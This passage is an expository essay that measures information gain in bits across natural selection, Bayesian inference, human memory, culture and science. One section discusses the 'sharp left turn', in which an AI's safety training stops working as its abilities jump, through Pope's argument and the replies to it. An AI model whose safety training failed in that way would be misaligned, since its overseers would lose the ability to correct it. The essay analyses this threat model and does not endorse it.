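Without recombination, selection can't keep gaining this much each generation, because the survivors resemble one another more than their parents' generation did, and only new mutations restore the variation. When survivors mix their genomes, some offspring get most of the good positions from both parents and others get few. This restores most of the variation, so the next round of selection can gain about as much as the last.

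A random genome already has $G$/2 good positions, so the number of good positions isn't the number of bits gained. KL divergence corrects for this by measuring the gain against a baseline of even odds at every position. By this measure, the first generation of selection gains only about 0.46 bits in total, however long the genome is, because it shifts the odds so slightly at each position. The same small shift adds more bits once the odds are uneven. When three quarters of the positions are good, each generation adds about 0.55√$G$ bits. In a very large, freely mixing population, going from a random genome to a perfect one takes roughly 2√$G$ generations, an average of √$G$/2 bits per generation. With 100 million positions, that is 5,000 bits per generation for 20,000 generations. MacKay's result therefore also holds when the gain is measured in bits, provided that his assumptions hold.

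Worden thinks they don't, mainly because fitness is not a sum. How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence in complicated ways, so the letters of its gene can't be improved independently. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so fitness is at least a product, which one useless enzyme can reduce to zero. Eyes and brains need even more parts to fit together. He also objects that MacKay's count has no clear relation to the traits that biologists study.

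The point about proteins is strong, but the point about products is weaker than it seems. In MacKay's model, the fitter half survives. If each good position multiplied fitness by 1.01 instead of adding one to it, individuals would rank in the same order and the same half would survive. Interactions that make a change good in one genome and bad in another would make the model fail. Such interactions are common, but many traits vary because of a large number of genes with small effects, and for those a sum is a fair approximation.

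Worden supports his limit with the example of a hypothetical new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. The right combination would almost never appear at once, so the organ evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. One individual in 16 has the first stage by chance. With a 2% advantage, that share takes about 130 generations to reach one half, and then the second stage can start. All ten stages take about 1,300 generations, so selection gains about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden could not think of a way for sex to speed this up.

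The example assumes its conclusion by requiring the stages to happen one after another. If each of the ten changes is useful by itself, all ten can spread at the same time, and recombination can bring together changes that spread in different families. The whole process could then take little longer than one stage. Worden's rate is about right for changes that are useful only in a fixed order, while MacKay's suits changes that are useful in any order.

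### A bound that grows with the population

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that does not require fitness to be a sum. They first define the cost of selection in a generation as

$$C = \sum_g x_g\, w_g \log_2 w_g$$

where $x_g$ is the share of the population with genotype $g$ (a particular set of gene variants) and $w_g$ is the fitness of that genotype relative to the average. $C$ is itself a KL divergence. It measures how far selection shifts the choice of a parent away from a random draw. If everyone has the same fitness, it is zero. If half the population leaves 20% more offspring than average and half leaves 20% fewer, it is 0.6 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.8, or about 0.03 bits.

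The information gained in a generation is then at most

$$\Delta D \le k\,N\,C$$

where $N$ is the population size and $k$ is the number of parents that selection chooses for each offspring, which is one for asexual organisms and two for sexual ones. (Where the state of the population is uncertain, $C$ is its average.)

MacKay's model fits within this limit. The surviving half has twice the average fitness and the other half has zero, so $C$ is one bit. With the same amount of selection, Worden gets one bit for the entire species, whereas here the bit applies to each choice of a parent. In a sexual population of 10,000, each individual has two parents, so there are 20,000 such choices per generation. The population could therefore gain up to 20,000 bits, four times MacKay's 5,000. A population of fewer than 2,500 could not gain 5,000 bits in a generation.

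Hledík and colleagues also explain why the older limits came out so low. Suppose that a new variant appears in one member of an asexual population of 100. Without selection, it has a 1% chance of spreading to everyone by luck. Selection can make this certain only if no other individual reproduces. This gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6, which is one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection can gain up to $N$ bits per unit of cost, but the amounts are tiny. For example, raising the variant's chance of spreading to everyone from 1% to 2% gains only 0.006 bits.

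The efficiency differs because some of the selection makes the good outcome more likely, while the rest changes the route by which the population reaches it. Strong selection makes a variant spread far faster than chance would, but the final genome doesn't show how fast the variant spread. Kimura and Worden used deterministic models, which leave out chance and so miss the efficient gains from slightly improving the odds of the good outcome.

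For a human-like species, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, the same as in the 20% example. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits in a million generations, which is a tenth of what the human genome could hold. They think it unlikely that this much accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

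The limit can also be far above the actual gain. In a population that is already well adapted, selection still has to remove harmful mutations, so some members die early or leave fewer offspring, but the population gains no information. Measuring fitness differences in a living population therefore gives only an upper limit on how much information it is gaining.

### Population, genotype and phenotype

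The limit applies to information about the state of a whole population. Hledík and colleagues distinguish three levels, each with its own KL divergence from what would happen without selection:

- $D(X)$, for the population: how common each genotype is.
- $D(G)$, for the genotype: the DNA of one individual drawn at random.
- $D(Z)$, for the phenotype: a trait of that individual, such as its height.

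The three always satisfy

$$D(X) \ge D(G) \ge D(Z)$$

The first gap between information at the population level and at the genotype level appears when selection changes how varied a population is without changing the average. Suppose a gene has two variants, and populations would usually contain a mixture of both without selection. Selection then makes every population uniform, but half of them end up with one variant and half with the other. An individual drawn at random is still equally likely to have either variant, so selection has added information only at the population level.

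The second gap exists because DNA doesn't fully determine traits. Two genotypes can produce overlapping ranges of height, so measuring an individual's height gives only part of the information its DNA would. Selection may also have favoured a genotype for some other trait.

The population, genotype and trait levels can hold similar amounts of information. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 independent genes, in which each good variant raised fitness by 1%. Once the population had settled, each gene held about 0.095 bits at the population level and 0.088 at the genotype level, or about 95 and 88 bits across all the genes. The only trait under selection, the number of good variants an individual carried, held 88 bits. Selection had barely changed the odds at any one gene, yet it had moved the trait far outside the range that random genomes would produce. This took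 only about 0.001 bits of selection per generation.

A ceiling on population-level information also applies to the other two levels, but the reverse doesn't hold. Even if fossils showed that an animal's visible traits had gained only a few bits, its DNA might have gained thousands. The per-generation limit holds only at the population level. Genotype-level information can rise by more than $kNC$ in a single generation, although its total since the start cannot exceed the total cost.

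Worden and MacKay differ over how genes interact and over what to count. Worden's measure registers only changes in spread, and in MacKay's model the average rises steadily while the spread stays much the same for a long time. Worden also counts information in traits and MacKay counts it in genomes, but that difference doesn't settle the dispute, because when fitness is a sum over genes, nearly all of the genotype's information shows up in the trait, as in the simulation.

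### The 25-megabyte ceiling

Natural selection also has to protect the information it has gained, because every generation copies DNA with some errors. Yudkowsky tried to turn this into a limit on the size of a useful genome in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). The argument went as follows:

1. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection removes seven eighths of the possibilities, which is three bits. Mammals manage roughly one bit per generation, shared by the entire gene pool.
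2. In the long run, each harmful mutation costs one death. A mutation that kills at once disappears at once, while one that rarely kills spreads to many individuals before it claims its one victim. It therefore takes as much selection to protect a slightly useful letter of DNA as a vital one.
3. Mammals miscopy about one letter in 10⁸ per generation, so one bit of selection can protect only about 10⁸ letters.
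4. At two bits a letter, this is 2 × 10⁸ bits, or 25 megabytes.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so nearly all of it would have to be junk. Yudkowsky thought the Human Genome Project had confirmed this when it found only about 25,000 genes that code for proteins.

He then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and the results contradicted it. Each pair of parents had four children with randomly mixed genes, and the fitter half of the population survived. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation in a faster language. In his version, the amount of information the population could support rose with the inverse *square* of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added the result to his post and advised readers not to cite his calculation.

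The mistake was in the second step, as a summary on the discussion site LessWrong explains. Each mutation, considered separately, may cause one death on average, but one death can remove many mutations because individuals with more harmful mutations than average are more likely to die.

A rough calculation gives the largest genome that selection can maintain when parents mix their genes freely. Suppose a genome has $L$ useful letters and each is miscopied with probability $\mu$, so every generation adds $\mu L$ errors to the average genome. If the average genome carries $M$ errors, the number varies between individuals by about $\sqrt{M}$. Removing the half of the population with the most errors then lowers the average by about $\sqrt{M}$, which offsets the new errors when $\mu L = \sqrt{M}$. If a population can tolerate errors in 1% of its useful letters, $M$ is $0.01L$, and the largest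 genome it can maintain has $L = 0.01/\mu^2$ useful letters. For an error rate of $10^{-8}$, this is $10^{14}$ letters, more than 30,000 times the size of the human genome.

The calculation shows only that mutation and a limited number of deaths don't by themselves impose a limit of 25 megabytes. It doesn't show that the human genome is full of information, because it assumes that the least fit half always dies and that luck plays no part, which is far from true of mammals. De Vladar and Barton give the same two scaling rules, in which selection can maintain about 1/$\mu$ genes in asexual organisms and as many as 1/$\mu^2$ in sexual ones with free recombination.

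Hledík and colleagues found that strong selection can maintain about 0.69/$\mu$ bits per unit of cost. With an error rate of 10⁻⁸ and a cost of one bit per generation, that gives 7 × 10⁷ bits, close to Yudkowsky's figure. Weak selection spread over many genes can maintain nearly $N/\mu$ bits per unit of cost, or nearly 10¹² at the same error rate in a population of 10,000. Yudkowsky's ceiling is therefore roughly right if every useful letter has a large effect on fitness, but much too low if most have only a slight effect. Nobody has yet proved a general limit on how much information a given cost can maintain.

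In the comments, Yudkowsky still could not see how removing half of a gene pool could add more than one bit to the frequencies of its genes. According to the calculation for MacKay's model, the first round of selection from a random start gains less than one bit, but later rounds gain more because the divergence from the baseline at first grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

Another reader raised a problem unrelated to deaths. If a computer program is built mostly from random pieces, and somebody has a limited number of chances to correct a bit, the finished program may depend on far more bits than that person corrected. Yudkowsky agreed that one bit per generation was not a limit on how many letters of DNA could change, and said that his ceiling applied to the letters that a genome needs to keep.

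### Sites that only look selected

The number of letters that a genome needs is easier to estimate than its information, and biologists have often used the first as a measure of the second. At least 7% of the human genome is under *purifying selection*, which means that small changes to that part usually reduce fitness. Peck and Waxman (2025) calculate in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* that 7% of the 700 megabytes needed to record a human genome is 49 megabytes, as much as the text of about 80 books. This is about twice Yudkowsky's ceiling, but his inputs were too rough for a factor of two to matter much.

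Peck and Waxman reject the method behind that estimate, which credits each protected site in the DNA with two bits. They use the *NK model*, a simple simulation of evolution in which the researcher can set how strongly genes interact. Every member of the population starts with the same random genotype. Mutations appear one at a time. Harmful ones vanish, and beneficial ones spread to everyone. Evolution stops when every possible single mutation would reduce fitness.

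If the genes don't interact, the population always reaches the best possible genotype. A random starting genotype has the wrong letter at about three quarters of its sites, and selection corrects them all. With 5 million sites, roughly the size of a bacterial genome, selection has picked out one sequence from 4^5,000,000 possibilities, which can fairly be described as a gain of 10 million bits.

The other extreme is maximal interaction, in which a change at one site alters the effect of every possible change elsewhere. Evolution then stops after an average of about ln(3$L$ − 1) beneficial mutations, where $L$ is the number of sites and 3$L$ is the number of possible single changes. For 5 million sites this is about 17 mutations, so only about one site in 300,000 has changed and the rest still have their random starting letters. Yet a change at any site would now be harmful, so counting protected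 sites would again give 10 million bits.

Their alternative, *reproductive information*, gives every possible type of organism a binary code word from a list that starts with the shortest: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Someone who knows nothing about natural selection would assign the words at random. Someone who knows how fit each type is, and expects fit types to be common, would give the fittest types the shortest words. Reproductive information is the average length of an organism's code word under the random assignment minus its average length under the fitness-based one.

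With 14 types, for example, the words have one, two or three digits and average 2.43. If no two types are equally fit, the fittest type gets a one-digit word, so its reproductive information is 1.43 bits. Peck and Waxman prove that the value always lies within four bits of

$$\log_2\frac{\Omega}{Q}$$

where $\Omega$ is the number of possible types and $Q$ is the number at least as fit as the one observed. For the fittest of 14 types the formula gives 3.8 bits, which is a poor match, but an error of less than four bits hardly matters for real organisms, which they expect to have thousands of bits or more. The formula is the same as functional information and, with all types equally likely, optimization power.

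For the maximally interacting genome, this formula gives a very different answer from counting sites. With so much interaction, each mutant's fitness is effectively a new random draw. Evolution stops at a genotype that is fitter than all of its 15 million neighbours, which puts it in roughly the top 1 in 15 million of all genotypes. This is a gain of about 24 bits, or about 1.4 bits for each of the 17 mutations.

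Counting protected sites isn't enough to determine the number of bits, because the same count is compatible with both 24 bits and 10 million. But no real genome has sites that interact as much as in this example, so we can't conclude from it that the 49-megabyte figure is wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

Unlike KL divergence, reproductive information would be close to zero if every environment contained the types least suited to it. $Q$ is hard to find in practice because a researcher would need to know the fitness of every genotype, and even ten sites allow more than a million. Peck and Waxman suggest working with traits instead, since fitness usually changes smoothly with a trait such as height, and a modest number of measurements is enough to estimate the rest. But the number of bits can then depend on whether the researcher uses height or its square root, even though each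 can be calculated from the other. They propose a solution to this problem in a separate study.

### From generations to years

To compare natural selection with learning or science, we need to convert these rates from bits per generation to bits per year. If a human generation lasts 25 years, one bit per generation is 0.04 bits per year for the whole species, and Kimura's 0.29 bits per generation is about 0.01 bits per year. The 600 bits that Hledík and colleagues allow for a population of 10,000 becomes 24 bits per year, and the 5,000 bits in MacKay's model becomes 200.

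The choice between these figures matters for arguments about human evolution. The human brain expanded rapidly over about two million years, or 80,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection could gain 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, in that time. Worden argues that only part of this went to the brain, so there was time for very little new design. He concludes that human brains share about 99% of their design with those of other primates, and that language must have grown mainly out of existing abilities. Worden's argument would fail at MacKay's rate, which would allow 400 million bits.

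Bacteria that divide once an hour go through 8,760 generations in a year. At one bit per generation, they would gain about 8,800 bits per year, roughly 220,000 times the human rate, entirely because their generations are shorter. Bacteria that divide once a day would gain 365 bits per year. MacKay's higher rate doesn't apply to bacteria, because they don't mix their genomes every time they reproduce, although they sometimes pick up DNA from one another.

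Bacteria can't have gained even one bit per generation for long. A genome of 5 million sites holds at most 10 million bits, so it would fill up in about 1,100 years at 8,800 bits per year, or about 27,000 years at 365 bits per year. Bacteria have existed for billions of years, so nearly all the selection in that time must have protected the information they already had or replaced it when conditions changed.

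## Learning, culture and science measured in bits

Geneticists can measure the rate of natural selection in bits because they have an equation for how one generation of selection changes a population. Measuring the rate of learning or science in a comparable way requires an equation for how a piece of evidence changes a set of beliefs. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence, is such an equation, and it has the same form as the one geneticists use.

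### One equation for selection and evidence

Suppose that type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of a population and leaves $f_i$ offspring per individual. If nothing mutates and the population is large enough for luck to cancel out, the type's share in the next generation is

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average number of offspring. This is the *replicator equation*. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of hypothesis $H_i$ after evidence $E$ as

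$$P(H_i\mid E) = P(H_i)\,\frac{P(E\mid H_i)}{P(E)}$$

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently pointed out the match between natural selection and Bayesian updating. A type's share of the population corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence (the *prior*), and the type's fitness corresponds to the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true (the *likelihood*).

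To compare the two, we can consider eight strains of bacteria in equal numbers and eight bags of black and white balls. Someone picks a bag at random, without saying which, and draws a white ball from it.

| Number of strains or bags | Offspring per bacterium | White balls in the bag | Share or probability of each, before | Share or probability of each, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
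| 2 | 2 | 40% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

The average bacterium has two offspring, so a strain with four doubles its share. Similarly, a white ball comes up 40% of the time overall, so drawing one makes a bag with 80% white balls twice as likely. Harper measures the information gained in such a step by the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one, which Hledík and colleagues call the cost of selection. For both the bacteria and the bags, it is ½ × log₂ 2 + ¼ × log₂ 1 + ¼ × log₂ ½, or 0.25 bits.

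A round of selection and a piece of evidence can therefore both be measured in bits. Learning by reward can be too, at least roughly, because the replicator equation also approximates reinforcement learning, as Shalizi notes. Thorndike's cats came to favour the acts that had opened the box, much as the strain with four offspring becomes more common in a population.

Even within this example, the number of bits depends on how the change is measured. Haldane measured the *intensity of selection* by how much the share of the best type had grown, on a logarithmic scale. Each of the two best strains has doubled its share, which makes one bit rather than 0.25. The distances covered in successive rounds also don't add up to the total distance from the start. A second round with the same numbers moves the population by another 0.18 bits, but its distance from the even start is then 0.81 bits, not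 0.43, because both rounds pushed in the same direction.

Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, started from the equation without mutation. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, reports his result that the equation no longer matches Bayesian updating once mutation is added. Mutation corresponds to the step in which a statistician predicts where a changing, hidden quantity will have moved before the next observation. In the example, it is as though someone might swap the bag between draws. If a tenth of the offspring mutate into one of the other seven strains at random, the gain from the first round falls from 0.25 bits to 0.20.

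Mutation also does something that evidence can't do, which is to add new types. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by something, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. Iacovacci therefore prefers to think of each mutation as a small experiment, with the parent as the control and the offspring as the treated case. He proves that, if fitnesses stay fixed, the change in average fitness splits exactly into a part due to selection and a part due to mutation:

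$$\Delta\bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[w\,\tau]}{\bar w}$$

Here $w$ is fitness and $\tau$ is the average effect of mutation on the offspring of a given type. For the eight strains, selection raises the average number of offspring from 2 to 2.75, and random mutation then lowers it to about 2.66.

*Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (Campbell, 2016) makes a much stronger claim, that natural selection, the growth of mental models, cultural evolution and science are all Bayesian inference. Iacovacci objects, following Shalizi, that this gets the analogy backwards. Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, but so does anything else that grows in proportion to its size. If $x_i$ is each account's share of the total, eight savings accounts with different interest rates follow the equation exactly, but that doesn't mean the bank is learning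 which account is best.

Nor does an equal number of bits mean an equal benefit. Piñero, Sowinski and colleagues (2025), in *Information bounds production in replicator systems*, work out what a bit is worth in a simple case. Raw material flows into a tank, where several kinds of molecule use it to copy themselves, and the copies flow out. The fastest copier eventually takes over. If it had a larger share at the start, more copies flow out along the way. Doubling its starting share, which is one bit in Haldane's sense, raises the average output by

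$$\frac{\phi\,\ln 2}{\tau\,\eta}$$

where $\phi$ is the rate at which the tank is flushed, $\tau$ is the length of the run and $\eta$ is the winner's copying rate. With $\phi = 1$, $\eta = 3$ and raw material arriving at a concentration of 1, the bit is worth 3.5% of the tank's steady output in a run of 10 time units, and 0.35% in a run of 100. The bit is the same in both runs, but the head start matters less when there is more time to catch up.

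### What a person does, and what a person keeps

Measurements of human learning in bits go back decades, although most of them measure something slightly different from learning.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects estimates of how fast people turn information into behaviour. The method is to count the different actions a person could have carried out in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, and take the logarithm. For example, a fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Hitting a different key counts as a different action, but hitting the same key harder doesn't (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026).

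Contests provide cleaner numbers, because the possibilities are easy to count. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a champion studies it for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A shuffled pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and a record holder memorized one in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. The record for memorizing binary digits in five minutes is 1,467, or 4.9 bits per second.

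The rates in Zheng and Meister's survey run from about 5 to 50 bits per second, so "10" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the spread probably comes from the baseline. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits and the same typist would work at 48 bits per second. That baseline is wrong for someone copying English, since typists slow down drastically when the letters are random, but it shows how much the calculated rate depends on what one assumes the typist already knows.

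All of these rates are tiny compared with the rate at which the senses take in information. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in an eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion.

The figure of 10 bits per second measures how fast people act, but a typist can copy a whole page without remembering a word of it. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, made several estimates of how much people retain. He based some on how fast people store and lose long-term memories, and others on how much information people would need to perform as they do.

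*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments behind the storage rate. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, they took true-or-false or multiple-choice tests, which can detect even a vague memory. Often a second group took the same test without studying the material, and the difference in scores showed how much the first group had remembered rather than guessed. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying and got close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

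*Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* explains how Landauer's model converts a memory-test score into bits. In the model, each picture has a random code of a fixed length, and mistakes are assumed to happen when two pictures share a code. There are 16,384 possible 14-bit codes, so after someone has seen 1,000 pictures, a new one has about a 6% chance of sharing a code with an old one. Someone asked which of two pictures is the old one has to guess in those cases, which gives an overall error rate of about 3%. The reverse calculation gives 13.8 bits per picture for a study in which adults scored 93%.

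This measures how well people can tell pictures apart, not how much of each picture they could describe. It also depends on the size of the test. If people saw twice as many pictures and still scored 93%, the model's estimate would rise by one bit for every picture, including those they had already seen.

Landauer's estimates of how much a person remembers in total came to around 10⁹ bits, or a little over 100 megabytes. Merkle thinks this figure is probably right only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer (1988) further qualified the estimates in the title of a follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

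Zheng and Meister set an upper limit by supposing that someone takes in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting. That is about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. It is five times the 6 × 10⁹ bits needed to write down every letter of a human genome. But only 7% of sites are under purifying selection, which suggests that most of those letters may have little function.

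The rate drops again if we count only what a learner needs for a particular ability. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* gets the figure in its title from a rough calculation with a lower bound, a best guess and an upper bound. That figure is about 12 million bits, which over 18 years comes to 1,800 bits a day, or 0.03 bits per waking second. In the same second, the child's eye takes in billions of bits, of which the child might act on ten and remember two.

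### A billion updates against one generation

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, compared learning with natural selection in a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly increase and the training meant to keep it safe stops working. People who expect it often cite human evolution, in which abilities rose abruptly after millions of years of slow change.

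Pope explained that rise by first comparing the speeds of learning and natural selection. In a human generation of 20 years, he counted about 1.2 billion updates to a brain, or roughly two per second, but only one round of natural selection. For most of history, nearly everything a person learned through these updates was lost at death. Once people could pass on what they had learned, some of it began to accumulate, and their abilities rose sharply. Pope argued that AI training does not waste learning in this way, so it gives no reason to expect the same kind of leap.

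His count compares steps of very different sizes. An update to a brain may add less than one bit. Zheng and Meister discuss an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The wiring changed in the part of their brains that handles vision, which must have involved a great many updates. But if the kittens learned perfectly that lines in their world lay within a 40-degree range instead of anywhere in 180 degrees, the KL divergence would be log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

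Landauer's rate gives a better estimate of how much is stored. Two bits per second for 16 hours a day over 20 years is about 840 million bits, before subtracting what is forgotten. That is 0.7 bits per update, so Pope's number happens to be a decent estimate of stored bits.

One round of selection may also add more than one bit. The maximum is about one bit by Worden's limit, 600 bits by the limit that Hledík and colleagues give for a human-like population, and 5,000 bits in MacKay's model with 100 million positions. Learning's advantage over selection is then a factor of 840 million, 1.4 million or 170,000. All three are large, but Pope's figure of 1.2 billion is 7,000 times the smallest.

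These ratios also compare a single brain with a whole population. A population of 10,000 people doesn't learn 10,000 times as much as one person, because its members mostly learn the same things, such as their language, the local paths and who their neighbours are.

Natural selection's bits are, by definition, changes in what survives, so genetic drift is excluded from the genome's total. The same test should exclude remembered faces and tunes from a person's total, because most of the 840 million bits a person stores make no difference to how well anyone does anything. If learning a language is typical of useful learning, the figure to compare is closer to 12 million bits.

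Selection also built the learning rule and the hunger and curiosity that determine what counts as success for a learner, so it deserves some of the credit for every update. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about the scientific method, which works because of the brain that applies it, so telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve little.

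The loss of learned information at death matters most in this comparison. When learners pass nothing on, as with Thorndike's cats, learning accumulates no information over a thousand generations, so even very slow selection is faster. Pope agrees, since his explanation depends on this point.

Even very little transmission would change this. If a human group added 600 bits of new and useful knowledge to its culture each generation, it would match the most that selection could add under Hledík and colleagues' limit. Those 600 bits are less than a millionth of what one member stores. But only new knowledge counts, so a child who learns its parents' language stores 12 million bits without adding any to the culture.

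The published replies to Pope are mostly about AI. Pope had accepted that progress might still be very fast if AI systems began to do AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a response later in 2023, thought routes like this were reason enough to expect a leap in AI, whatever had caused the human one. Steven Byrnes, writing in 2025, accepted that natural selection is a poor analogy for AI training, but thought human progress from stone tools to spacecraft is a good one. People made that progress with much the same brains and no outside teacher, and a machine that could keep learning by itself might do something similar. Both objections would still hold if Pope's ratio were a thousand times smaller.

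### Hawking's library

For culture, the best-known comparison in bits comes from Stephen Hawking's lecture *Life in the Universe*. He estimated that the useful information in human DNA had changed by a few million bits in the several million years since our ancestors split from the other apes, or about one bit per year. About 50,000 new books appear in English every year, which at two million bits each makes 100 billion bits. Hawking granted that most of this is worthless, but thought culture still adds useful information millions or even billions of times faster than DNA does.

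The two numbers count different things. The bit per year includes only changes to DNA that spread through the species and did some good. The 100 billion includes everything that anyone printed. Making them comparable takes a few steps:

1. **Compress the books.** Two million bits is about right for a book of 400,000 characters at five bits each. At one bit per character, the figure for English that Zheng and Meister use, the book holds 400,000 bits, and a year's books hold 2 × 10¹⁰.
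2. **Count everything that DNA "prints".** At one copying error per 100 million letters, a child who inherits six billion letters has about 60 new mutations. About 130 million children are born each year, so they carry nearly 8 billion new letters. At two bits each, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits.
3. **Find the share that selection kept.** Hawking's bit per year is an average over a long past, when there were far fewer people. In a population of 10,000 with a 25-year generation, about 400 children a year grow up to replace their parents, and they carry 24,000 new letters, or about 50,000 bits. If one bit per year was useful and lasted, selection kept one in 50,000.
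4. **Apply the same share to the books.** One in 50,000 of 2 × 10¹⁰ bits is 400,000 bits per year, or one book.

In raw symbols, the world's babies produce about as much novelty in a year as English-language publishers do. Culture's advantage has to come from the share of its novelty that is worth keeping. If that share were as low as it was for DNA, culture would still be 400,000 times faster than Hawking's genome. If publishers and readers kept a larger share, equivalent to ten good books a year from the 50,000, culture would be four million times faster, within the range Hawking gave.

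There is no good way to choose between one book, ten or a thousand. Hawking's figure of one bit per year is also a guess, although it lies between Worden's limit of 0.04 bits per year and the 24 bits per year that Hledík and colleagues allow. A book may also last for reasons other than its quality. Readers keep novels in print because other people are reading them, just as violin makers copied outlines that had no effect on the sound.

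The length of a scientific text doesn't measure how much science has learned. A chemistry book that explains burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, can take up as many bits as one that explains it by oxygen, and libraries keep both. Experiments provided evidence against phlogiston, and a count of selected bits would have to measure the effect of that evidence.

### Scoring an eclipse

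Such a count requires a list of rival hypotheses, a prior probability for each, and the probability of the evidence under each one, as the equation at the start of this section shows. Historians can rarely supply all three. The eclipse of 29 May 1919 is an unusually good case because the astronomers wrote down the rival hypotheses in advance.

Frank Dyson, Arthur Eddington and Charles Davidson considered three possibilities for how far the Sun's gravity bends the light of stars that appear close to its edge. The light might not bend at all, it might bend by 0.87 seconds of arc, as it would if Newton's law of gravity applied to it, or it might bend by 1.75 seconds, as Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted. One team photographed the eclipse from Príncipe, an island off West Africa, and another from Sobral in Brazil.

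The Príncipe plates gave a deflection of 1.61 arcseconds with a "probable error" of 0.30, which means that half of all such measurements should fall within 0.30 of the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve with that spread, this result is about four times as probable under Einstein's value as under the Newtonian one, and more than 600 times as probable as under no bending of light. If each of the three hypotheses starts with a probability of one third, their probabilities become 79%, 21% and 0.1%. The KL divergence of these from the starting probabilities is 0.83 bits.

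The best plates from Sobral gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds, with a probable error of 0.12. This is slightly above Einstein's prediction but far from Newton's, and the odds are about 100 million to one in Einstein's favor. The probability of Einstein's theory is now practically 100%, and the total information gain is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

The evidence was mixed, because a second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93 seconds, close to the Newtonian value. The astronomers had good reason to give its plates little weight, since the images were out of focus. But before applying Bayes' theorem, someone has to judge how probable a blurred result is under each hypothesis.

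The prior matters just as much. A physicist who gave Einstein's value a 1% chance beforehand would have gained 6.6 bits from the same plates. One with no theory in mind, who thought every value from 0 to 4 seconds equally likely, would have gained 2.4 bits from the best Sobral result. As with the violin makers, no model supplies the baseline, which here is what physicists in 1919 would have believed without evidence.

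None of these totals, including the astronomers' 1.58 bits, counts the invention of the theory, because the count begins only when the list of rival predictions is complete. In 1911 Einstein predicted that light would bend by about half the later value, because his calculation left out the curvature of space. A list of rivals made that year would not have included 1.75 arcseconds, so no photograph could have raised its probability above zero. Adding it to the list was equivalent to an extraordinarily beneficial mutation.

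One could try to include the invention by starting with every theory that physicists could write down and giving longer ones a smaller prior. If it took 1,000 bits to write down general relativity in some agreed notation, its prior would be one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the evidence would have to supply about 1,000 bits. Two small sets of photographs couldn't supply that many, so most would have to come from earlier evidence, such as the orbits of the planets and the fact that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. But the total would depend on the notation, which is as arbitrary as the number of digits on a display.

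The speed also depends on the period of time counted. Einstein published his prediction in November 1915, and the astronomers announced their result in November 1919. The speed over those four years is 0.4 bits per year, which is slower than Hawking's estimate for human DNA. The eclipse was total for about five minutes, and counting only those minutes would give 0.3 bits per minute, or about 170,000 bits per year.

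Science is fast because scientists work on many questions at once. To reach the 400,000 bits per year that one book in 50,000 would represent, they would need to settle about 250,000 non-overlapping questions every year, each yielding as many bits as the eclipse question. They publish a few million papers a year, so this is not absurd. But many papers address the same question, some report answers that later turn out to be wrong, and hardly any list the rival hypotheses and their prior probabilities.

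## Rates of change in measurable traits

Measuring a beak or an arrowhead takes only a ruler, whereas counting bits requires a list of rival hypotheses for science and a model of what would happen without selection for genes. Biologists and archaeologists have recorded the sizes of many animal traits and artefacts at two or more dates, so they can calculate how fast the average changed. The resulting rates are in the same units for animals and artefacts, but they include changes that benefited no one.

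### Darwins and haldanes

J. B. S. Haldane, who had the idea of counting selective deaths, also proposed the *darwin*, in 1949. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) in a million years:

$$d = \frac{\ln x_2 - \ln x_1}{\Delta t}$$

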